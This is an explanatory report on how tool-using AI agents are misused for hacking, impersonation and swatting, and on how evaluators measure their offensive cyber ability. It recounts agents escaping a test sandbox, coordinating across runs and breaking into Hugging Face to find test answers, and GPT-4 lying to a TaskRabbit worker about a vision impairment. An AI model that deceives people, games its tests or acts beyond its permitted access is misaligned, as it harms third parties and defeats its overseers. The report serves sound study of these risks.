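# Malicious uses of language models with tool and network access: hacking, impersonation and swatting

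## What tools and network access add, and the three misuses

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers now connect these models to other software, so a model's output can open a web page, run code, send an email or place a phone call. Most people use these systems for ordinary work, but some use them to break into computers or impersonate others. Computer-generated voices have also been used in swatting, which means falsely reporting violence at a place so that armed police are sent there. All three are forms of misuse, which is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system.

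### From writing text to acting

Suppose someone wants to book a restaurant table. A model that only writes text can suggest what to say on the phone, but the person still has to make the call.

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing the next action. An ordinary program runs the loop. Suppose a user types one sentence asking for a table at a particular restaurant at seven o'clock. The program passes the request to the model with a list of tools, such as a web search, a calendar and a phone line. The model first outputs a line of text in a fixed format that names the search tool and the restaurant. The program reads that line, runs the search and adds the restaurant's phone number and opening hours to the text the model receives next. The model then outputs a line that names the phone line and the number. When the host answers,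 speech-recognition software turns the host's words into text, the model writes a reply and a speech synthesiser reads it out. The host says that seven o'clock is full but a table is free at half past eight. The request did not cover that, so the agent checks the calendar and finds the evening free. It takes the table, gives the user's name, enters the booking in the calendar and reports back to the user.

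Even in an agent, the model only writes text, and the surrounding program carries out the actions. What an agent can do therefore depends on which tools are connected to it and what those tools can access. A tool that runs code on an isolated computer (a "sandbox") can damage that computer and little else. With a network connection, the same tool can reach other people's machines.

The loop also changes what happens after an error. A text-only model's wrong answer stays on the screen, where a person may catch it. An agent gets the result of each action back and can try something else, as it did when seven o'clock was full. It can also build on a mistake, such as a misheard date, possibly with nobody watching. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes agents as "systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight".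 The experts count that limited oversight as a risk in itself, because it gives people less chance to step in before a failure does damage. It also appeals to offenders, because one person can start many copies of an agent and leave them to work.

### Hacking, impersonation and swatting

Hacking means getting into a computer system without its owner's permission. A hacker may attack the system itself, using code (an exploit) that takes advantage of a flaw in its software (a vulnerability), or may deceive someone who already has access (social engineering). Phishing, the most common form of social engineering, uses messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. Hackers usually want data, money or lasting access to the system, and they harm both the owner and everyone whose records the system holds.

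Impersonation means posing as a particular person or organisation so that someone acts on the false belief. The person deceived might be a grandparent, a payroll clerk or a bank's call handler, and the offender generally wants money or information. Impersonation often harms both the person who pays and the person whose name, face or voice the offender uses. A voice clone is a synthetic voice made to sound like a particular person, so it is directly suited to impersonation.

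In swatting, the offender deceives the emergency services and harms someone else. The FBI defined it in a 2026 notice as a hoax report of an immediate threat to life, meant to draw a large armed response to an unsuspecting victim. The offender typically wants to cause fear or disruption or to take revenge, and need not make any money. The target may not know about the call until officers arrive, and people have been hurt and killed in the confusion.

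The three misuses overlap. A phishing email in a manager's name is an impersonation and may also be the first step of a hack. All three also use some research on the target, a false identity, and a channel such as email or a phone line. An agent with a browser, a writing model and a synthetic voice can help with each of these.

The three misuses differ greatly in how much has to go right. An intrusion into a well-run network may take twenty steps in sequence. If each step works 95 per cent of the time and any failure ends the attempt, the whole chain succeeds only about 36 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). If each failed step can be retried once, the figure rises to about 95 per cent. These numbers are invented, and retries help less in practice because whatever blocked the first try will often block the second. But the example shows why noticing and recovering from errors matters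 so much in hacking, and why progress there can look sudden.

That ability was the weak point until recently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which rests on evidence from before December 2025, described fully autonomous attacks as limited. The trade outlet TechInformed listed the failures behind that judgement: agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of an operation's progress and could not recover from simple errors without human help. By July 2026, however, agents had completed a long intrusion against a live platform.

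Swatting needs only one call that a dispatcher believes. The ability to sustain a long technical task adds almost nothing, and offenders succeeded with their own voices long before synthetic ones were convincing. A steep rise in models' scores on hacking tests, though strong evidence about hacking, is therefore only weak evidence about swatting. Impersonation ranges from a single phone call to weeks of messages, and an agent is more useful in the longer schemes.

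### Uplift and degrees of autonomy

If offenders could already do these things, the AI matters only for what it adds. The usual word for this is uplift: how much more a person can do with the AI than with the means they had before. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring it as a ratio:

U = performance of people with the AI ÷ performance of people without it

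An uplift of 1 means that the AI added nothing. People in the comparison group, who don't have the AI, can still use search engines and manuals, because any AI would look powerful next to people with no resources. Vaccaro and colleagues also ask for a third group, in which the AI does the task alone. If people alone complete 10 per cent of a set of tasks, people with the AI 30 per cent, and the AI alone 25 per cent, uplift is 3. But people with the AI do only 1.2 times as well as the AI alone, so most of the gain comes from the model and the people mainly pass its work along.

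When people working alone complete no tasks, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that warrants the closest scrutiny. That reading is sensible but less reliable in a small study, where a score of zero may only mean that nobody skilled took part. The ratio can also mislead when success rates are low. A rise from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent has the same U as a rise from 10 to 50 per cent, but few people would worry about them equally, so a reported uplift should come with the underlying success rates.

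*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. This caution is fair, since uplift can be zero, or negative if the AI misleads people.

How much the AI adds is a separate matter from how much of the work it does. Three terms mark the second scale:

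- **Assisted:** the AI helps a person who carries out the operation, for instance by correcting the grammar of a phishing email.
- **Semi-autonomous:** the AI does much of the work under a person's direction. The person might pick the target and approve the main steps.
- **Autonomous:** the AI runs the operation without a person at each stage.

Until late 2026, Google's investigators mostly saw AI speeding up work that people still directed. In November they reported what they believe is the first attack with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). People are still responsible for an autonomous attack, because somebody built the system, paid for the models and set it going.

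High autonomy does not imply high uplift. A skilled group that automates a job it could have done by hand may mostly save time, while a novice using a model that only assists may manage something they could not have done before.

### Harm that nobody ordered

An AI system can also do harm against the wishes of the people running it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies such cases as malfunctions, separate from malicious use. Outside observers can easily confuse the two, as one case from the summer of 2026 shows.

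In July 2026 agents running OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, with reduced safeguards, in a sandbox meant to keep them off the open internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how the agents got out, left messages for one another across test runs that should have been separate, and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages were among those 198. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system but could not name the model. OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later, in a statement describing the models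 as ["hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal](#). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

People at OpenAI had asked the agent to hack, but only test software, not another company. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, objected to the word "rogue" because the hacking had been requested. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the agent did what its instructions called for and that "its way out of it was to cheat". The case is not misuse, because no one chose Hugging Face as a victim. Hugging Face had no way of knowing this when it saw a capable intruder and reported a crime.

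On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court for unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state puts the number of agents at about 700, and alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing but publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, as Xinhua reported. It is seeking court orders, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging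 Face hack*. The state also alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, whereas OpenAI (2026), in its July statement, credited its own security team with finding the activity.

The state has yet to prove its case, and it alleges recklessness and deception, not intent to attack Hugging Face. The incident is evidence of what agents can do to a live system, and a person could deliberately order an agent to do the same. It is weaker evidence of what an ordinary customer could do, because the main model was never for sale and OpenAI had switched off protections that its public products have.

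### What each kind of evidence can show

The Hugging Face case also shows that a developer sees far more of a model's part in an attack than the victim does. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 logged events and could reconstruct the intruder's path, but it could not tell which model was behind the intrusion. OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning, including a passage that called the intrusion "arguably unauthorized" shortly before the work continued. The developer also decides how much of this evidence to publish.

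According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, test results from before a model's release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world, a problem the report calls the "evaluation gap". Vaccaro and colleagues add that red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, tends to end once the output appears. It usually doesn't measure whether a user could have acted on the output or found the same material through a search engine. Experiments with human participants can measure this, but for ethical reasons they can use only harmless stand-in tasks.

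| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Which dangers experts expected, and their reasons | Whether, when and how often the harm occurred |
| Laboratory tests | What a model can do on a fixed task | Live defences, and what people could do without the AI |
| Experiments on people | Whether a message or voice deceives, and how much the AI adds | Real stakes and real offenders |
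| Provider logs (a developer's records of use) | What users asked for and what the model did | Use of other models, later harm, and cases the developer keeps private |
| Investigators' and victims' reports | What happened on real systems, and the damage | Often the model and its share of the work; attacks nobody noticed |
| Court and police records | Who did what to whom, as alleged or proved | Unsolved cases, and the AI's part where the charge does not turn on it |

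## What was predicted before such models were in wide use

Between 2018 and early 2024, researchers, police and AI developers published forecasts of how criminals would use AI. Some reasoned from general properties of the technology, while others tried out existing chatbots or tested them on set tasks. They predicted much of the hacking and impersonation that followed, but not swatting.

### More attacks, by more people, on more targets

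In February 2017, experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, drones and counterterrorism met in Oxford to discuss how people might use AI to do harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) presented the findings of that workshop and of later research by its 26 authors. It covered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years.

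Brundage and colleagues argued mainly that AI would reduce the labour needed for attacks. An attacker used to have to choose between sending one crude message to thousands of people and writing tailored messages to a few. Spear phishing works better than ordinary phishing, but somebody has to pick the target, research the target's contacts and write something plausible. Software that does this work cheaply, and can run in many copies, removes much of the trade-off. They inferred that more people would be able to attack, attack more often, and go after victims who had not been worth the effort before. They also expected some people to become more willing to attack, because automation makes attackers harder to trace and more psychologically distant from their victims.

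"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a 2018 report, saw no obvious reason why synthetic voices could not become indistinguishable from real recordings, which would open new ways to impersonate people. It also predicted that AI would speed up the discovery of software flaws and adapt intrusions to the target's reactions. It was cautious about when hacking would be automated, noting that the winner of a 2016 contest between automated hacking systems, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, did poorly against human experts. The report identified no publicly documented AI-based attack, though in one survey 62 per cent of respondents at Black Hat, a security conference, expected AI attacks within a year.

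Forecasts like this are hard to score. Brundage and colleagues gave the scenarios no probabilities and wrote that they were not "definitive forecasts", so a scenario that never happened does not count against them. In November 2026, more than three years after the five-year window closed, Google reported the first apparent case of automated hacking in its fullest form.

*Spear Phishing with Large Language Models* (Hazell, 2023) tested the argument about labour. Hazell, an Oxford researcher with no formal background in cybersecurity, used OpenAI's models and public biographies to generate a personalised phishing message for each of more than 600 British Members of Parliament. The main steps took a few hours. Each message cost less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with the stronger GPT-4, so the "fraction of a cent" in the paper's summary applies only to GPT-3.5.

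The study had no recipients. It could therefore establish cost, speed and scale, but not success. Hazell judged the messages realistic, and GPT-4 did work in an MP's career and family background where the older GPT-3 produced a form letter. Whether an MP would have believed the message, or a spam filter would have let it through, is a separate matter. The two quantities fit together simply. If a message costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker breaks even when each success brings in

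v = c ÷ p

If a hand-written message costs $10 of somebody's time and one in a hundred works, each success must bring in $1,000 to cover the cost. If a model writes the messages for 3 cents each, $3 is enough at the same success rate, and $30 is enough if they work only a tenth as often. These numbers are invented and leave out other costs, such as sending the messages, but they show how a lower cost per message can by itself make many more people worth targeting. They don't predict how many people would be deceived, since 600 messages would produce about six victims at the higher success rate and fewer than one at the lower. Researchers have since measured how often real recipients click on AI-written messages, which gives an estimate of the success rate.

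### What the first chatbots could do

Europol's *ChatGPT* (2023), published on 27 March, describes workshops in which the European Union police agency's experts on organised crime, cybercrime, counterterrorism and other fields looked for criminal uses of the chatbot. They started with GPT-3.5 and checked again when OpenAI released GPT-4 that month. Every use they had identified still worked, and some of GPT-4's answers were more advanced.

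Europol's experts thought the chatbot was already extremely useful for phishing. Spelling mistakes had long given phishing emails away, but a criminal with basic English could now write convincingly as a company or a particular person. The experts could get it to produce only simple tools for cybercrime, but they thought even these would help someone without technical knowledge get started. Europol named two future dangers, which were "dark LLMs" (chatbots without safeguards, hosted on hidden parts of the internet) and chatbots combined with systems that produce synthetic media.

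Workshops like these show what a model will produce for experts, who may get more from it than a beginner would because they know what to ask. Europol also wrote that criminals had quickly used ChatGPT to create malicious software, but its example was a demonstration by the security company Check Point. Europol's expectation that systems would be joined together has come true in agents that can hold a phone call.

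OpenAI had meanwhile hired outside cybersecurity experts to test GPT-4. Their findings were less alarming than Europol's and appeared in the system card, a safety account of the model included in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing exploits for them. It drafted realistic phishing emails when given background on the target, but it struggled with factual tasks such as listing targets. OpenAI concluded that the model did not improve on existing tools for scouting a target, exploiting flaws or moving through a network.

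The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could act by itself. ARC connected early versions of the model to a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC found this system ineffective at making money, setting up more copies and avoiding being shut down.

One episode from these tests became well known. According to OpenAI's short account, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get them to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep automated programs out. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker sent the answer.

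METR's *The TaskRabbit example* gives a fuller record, which includes much more human help. The researchers told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and should hire a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They also supplied a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. They had not yet built a browsing tool, so one of them typed and clicked as the model directed and described each page to it in text. The model wrote the job advert, offered $20 and picked a worker, who opened the account. When the login page then showed another CAPTCHA, the model's next step was to pass the puzzle to a copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. The researcher replaced that step with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs.

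But the model itself produced the lie about having a vision impairment, and no researcher suggests it in the published record. The lie did not lead to a successful login, because the last CAPTCHA had expired by the time the model submitted the worker's answer, and the researcher then ended the test. METR explains that researchers helped the model deliberately, to explore abilities just beyond its reach.

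*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case and notes how much humans helped the model, but still describes GPT-4 as "fully capable of getting humans to do things for it". One worker doing a paid, harmless-looking job is weak evidence for that claim. The case better supports the narrower claim that a general-purpose model could produce a plausible lie when one was useful. Models have become much better at long tasks since then. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's estimates rose from programming tasks that take a person 4 minutes, for GPT-4, to tasks that take 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

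### From separate steps to a whole attack

A model that can write a phishing email or explain a software flaw may still be unable to carry out a whole attack. In February 2024 the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, published DFRLab's *Hacking with AI*, which divides an attack into five phases. The report reviews the published evidence on each phase and assesses separately whether AI helped beginners and whether it helped experts.

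| Phase | What the attacker does | How much AI helped, as of early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | Faster searching and summarising, mainly useful to attackers with few resources |
| Gaining access | Deceives someone or exploits a flaw | Real help with phishing and faked audio or video; no better than existing tools at finding flaws |
| Escalation and movement | Gains more rights and reaches other systems | Little evidence of any benefit beyond basic commands |
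| Impact | Steals data or locks it for ransom | Modest help with code, which criminals could already buy |
| Evasion | Hides from the defenders | Some help for experts who knew what to ask for |

DFRLab found no evidence yet that a model could complete several phases of an attack without human help. Agents at the time were too unreliable. DFRLab cited an evaluation in which an agent built on GPT-4 completed 42 per cent of command-line tasks and 29 per cent of web-browsing tasks. If an attack required five such command-line tasks in a row, without retries, the chance of completing all five would be about 1 per cent (0.42 to the power of 5).

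The paper predicted that this would not last. It said models would probably get better at finding software flaws, because defenders were investing heavily in that ability, and it warned of "extreme risk" from any model that could link the phases by itself. The paper's finding was out of date by July 2026 at the latest, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The search-engine objection

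Sceptics responded to many of these warnings by arguing that a chatbot trained largely on public text only repeats what a search engine already finds, so a criminal gains little from it.

Europol acknowledged that all the information ChatGPT provided was freely available on the internet. Hazell thought most of the malicious code hackers were getting from chatbots was almost certainly weaker than what they could already find online. DFRLab pointed out that society accepts search engines and security scanners, even though they materially help hackers, because they are so useful to everyone else.

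Europol argued that a chatbot makes public information much easier to use because it gives specific steps and answers follow-up questions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave some evidence for this from another field, weapons proliferation. Testers put questions to both GPT-4 and search engines, and GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without loss of accuracy. But the testers chose the questions, and faster research does not necessarily give someone a new ability to do harm.

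In June 2023, DFRLab compared ChatGPT with Google as an aid to hacking. Four people, three of whom had no coding experience, spent a week on online games that teach basic security testing, using either ChatGPT or Google for help at each level. They found ChatGPT much quicker when they needed a single command. It was less useful on open-ended problems, and its mistakes could waste a lot of time. One wrong answer had 25 of its 30 characters right, including those at the beginning and end, so the error was easy to miss. One participant spent more than an hour pursuing a wrong approach after a mistake of this kind.

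Four people are too few to measure how much the chatbot helped, and it ran on GPT-3.5, which was no longer OpenAI's best model. The result is weak evidence for the sceptics' view on the harder tasks and for their opponents' view on the easy ones.

The sceptics had a good case in 2023 if lack of knowledge had been holding offenders back, because most of the knowledge was public. But Brundage and colleagues had based their forecast on labour from the start, and the sceptics' objection does not address that. A search engine cannot write 600 personal letters or keep up a conversation with everyone who replies. The objection is weaker still against today's agents, which carry out steps that a search engine only helps a person to find.

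### False emergency calls

False emergency calls do not appear in the 2018 scenarios, the criminal uses in Europol's public report (a longer version went only to police), OpenAI's accounts of the cybersecurity and ARC tests, Hazell's paper or DFRLab's five phases. Two of these forecasts included similar deceptions. Hazell mentioned scammers who cloned voices to convince people that a relative was in distress, and DFRLab described how an attacker might use a faked image of an accident at the victim's home or workplace. In both cases the offender deceives the person who will pay or give up access, and no police are involved.

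Forecasters probably overlooked swatting because they mostly looked for places where AI would save labour or replace skill, and a swatting call needs little of either. In 2018, however, Brundage and colleagues expected people to attack more readily when a machine hid their identity and kept them at a distance from the victim. A synthetic voice can do both for a swatter, but their examples were drones and autonomous weapons.

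## Laboratory tests of hacking ability

In early 2024 DFRLab found no evidence that a model could carry out several phases of an attack without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, now tests models for that ability. On 1 December 2026 it announced that two OpenAI models had broken through its hardest practice network in every run they completed. It published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

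### Practice networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which evaluators stage attacks. The Zero Energy range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but not in this one. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the agents received only a goal, which was administrative control of the research department's Windows machines.

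GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model use, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Luck can't be the main explanation for GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes, but they don't prove that it never fails. A model that succeeded 80 per cent of the time would have about a 7 per cent chance of succeeding in all 12 runs (0.8 to the power of 12).

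AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." That expectation was understandable, because models had recently failed at much easier ranges. Until April 2026, no model had finished The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

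| AISI's report | Range | Model | Attempts that reached the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 12 of 12 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 11 of 11 that finished |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version (Anthropic) | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version (Anthropic) | 6 of 10 |
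| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0 of 10 |

Evaluators can score a model's performance on a range by how far it gets on average or by how often it reaches the end, and the two scores can rank models differently. Suppose a model attempts The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, ten times and gets stuck after step 12 each time. Its average progress is 37.5 per cent and its completion rate is zero. If another model gets stuck after step 4 nine times and finishes once, its average progress is only 6.8 steps, or 21 per cent, but its completion rate is 10 per cent.

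The real April results in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* show a similar pattern. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, but most of that lead came from the three runs that Mythos Preview completed. Those runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18, little more than Opus 4.6's average.

A small gain in reliability at each step can also greatly increase the share of runs a model completes. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that got each one right 96.3 per cent of the time would finish about 30 per cent of its runs, and one that got each right 98.4 per cent of the time would finish about 60 per cent. AISI measured a rise of that size in the completion rate between two versions of Mythos Preview, within about a month. The calculation only illustrates how such a jump can happen, because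 real steps are not equally hard and ten attempts are too few to measure either completion rate precisely.

Which score is more useful depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to lock a whole company's files for ransom has to reach the last step or come close, but one who wants a single department's records might have them halfway through, so a completion rate of zero does not prove that a model is harmless. Failures can also be misleading. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

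### Puzzles with a hidden answer

A practice network takes months to build, so evaluators have only a few. They have many more "capture the flag" puzzles, which are short exercises that security professionals use for training and competitions. Each puzzle has a string of text (the flag) hidden in a system with a security flaw. A model that finds and exploits the flaw can read the string, and a program then checks the answer. This makes scoring easy and objective, but each puzzle tests one skill in isolation.

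The first studies of hacking agents used small tasks like these, along with known flaws in real software. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 publicly reported flaws. The agent exploited 87 per cent of them with the public description and 7 per cent without it. *Cybench* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 competition puzzles. Without hints, the best models of the time solved only puzzles that the fastest human team had solved within 11 minutes.

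AISI sorts its own 96 tasks by how much security experience a person would need. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst. Apprentice tasks need one to three years of experience, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten. According to AISI, models solved about 10 per cent of the apprentice tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. No model completed an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at expert tasks.

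Some observers thought Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos Preview could do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests. AISI's puzzle scores support that comparison. On the advanced expert tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 per cent, Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent and GPT-5.4 52.4 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A rival with similar ability shows that Mythos Preview was not unique, but doesn't show that it was less capable than Anthropic had said.

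AISI also converts puzzle results into a "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes with a given reliability. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* the chosen reliability is 80 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a horizon of 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of

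2^(t ÷ d)

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time d at 8 months, or growth by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, or a factor of nearly 6 a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend.

The measure has weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test could no longer measure how long a task the model could handle. AISI could still calculate time horizons for such models only because it limited them to 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Without that limit, the models succeed too often for the method to work.

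### Known flaws in real software

Puzzle authors invent the flaws in their puzzles, which may be tidier than those in real software, so other tests use flaws that researchers have already found and reported. The evaluator sets up an unrepaired copy of the software on an isolated machine, and the model has to produce an exploit that works on it. Tests differ in what they count as success. Triggering a fault is usually easier than using it to take control, and models can be good at one and poor at the other. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model had improved at finding flaws but was far behind the company's more specialised Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Anthropic had not trained Opus 5 specifically for security work, and it attributed the model's skill to general progress.

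A model's training text may also contain descriptions of old flaws, and sometimes working exploits for them, a problem evaluators call contamination. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of known flaws. OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The model scored 39.0 per cent on the new version, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch by the technology company noze.

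Memory may not explain the whole difference, because the newer flaws may also be harder. But the perfect score on the old test was a poor guide to how the model would do on unfamiliar flaws. OpenAI had not set out to measure whether the model could discover new flaws, but during the new test it found and used two that nobody had reported before. OpenAI began disclosing them to the software's maintainers. noze reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face.

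The security testing firm Irregular sets a harder task in its FrontierCyber tests, in which models look for previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are a poor guide to which challenges are difficult for a model, at least in the middle of the scale. AISI makes a similar point about its time horizons, noting that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and that they easily complete others that people find hard.

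Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 smaller challenges "at least once", which is a more generous way of counting than an average success rate. If a model solves a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds in 20 per cent of attempts has a 67 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries. Counting one success in five tries as a pass is reasonable for an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the software, where failures cost only money, but it overstates the model's ability if each failed attempt could alert the target.

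OpenAI concluded from its own tests and assessments by experts that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in its safety framework. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. AISI said the Zero Energy results support this rating for both Astra models. In September, Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its strongest models for security work up to then, matching or exceeding Mythos 5 across its tests.

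### People with and without a model

In all these tests the model works alone, so they do not measure uplift, which is how much a model helps a human attacker. AISI did not measure uplift for the Astra models. A direct measurement would give novices harmless hacking tasks and compare those who have the model against a group without it.

There is little public evidence of this kind for hacking, probably partly because such studies are expensive. DFRLab's 2023 comparison had only four participants. A study needs about 60 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 10 to 30 per cent at the usual significance level. A practice network that takes an expert 20 hours would take novices far longer, and a new model might well be released before they finished.

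Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, a safety report from November 2025, describes how the company studied several high-impact cyberattacks and asked specialists to estimate what each step costs an attacker. The company then considered how far AI could reduce those costs. This method at least directs attention to the steps that matter. If finding a flaw accounts for 10 per cent of an attack's cost, a model that does it for nothing saves the attacker only 10 per cent, however high its test score. But the result depends on experts' estimates rather than measurements of actual people.

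Tests of a model working alone are indirect evidence about uplift. If an agent can cross a network when told only the goal, a person who can start that agent does not need to know how to do it. The person still needs access to the model without its safeguards, the software that runs it, and a way to reach the target, all of which AISI supplied in its tests. So the Zero Energy result is good reason to expect high uplift for someone who has those things, but it is much weaker evidence about a beginner with an ordinary account.

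### What the tests leave out

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team watched the network, and no person or AI responded to signs of intrusion. In The Last Ones, setting off alerts carried no penalty. A real intruder usually has to stay unnoticed, and a median run of more than 15 hours would give a watchful security team plenty of time to act. These results don't show whether a team would have caught the agents, or whether the agents would have worked more stealthily if alerts had had consequences.

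Zorz lists several other ways the simulation differed from a real company's network. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked updates released from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, which AISI called unusual. An error in the set-up also let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outside, a better starting position than AISI had intended.

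Some of these simplifications may have made the test harder. Zero Energy had no real users to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that build up in large organisations, both of which intruders often exploit. A well-run simulated network with nobody defending it may be harder to enter than a neglected real one. It is probably easier to enter than a well-run real one, but AISI's results cannot show how much easier.

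Evaluators also switch safeguards off, because refusals would hide what the model can do. The scores then describe a product that ordinary customers do not get, particularly now that OpenAI restricts access to its most advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 show how large the difference can be. On tests such as exploit development, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 has classifiers that detect security work and hand it to Opus 4.8, so it performed about as well as that model, as Anthropic reported in June 2026. Scores with safeguards off still indicate what a model could do for anyone who steals it, gets round its protections or works for its developer.

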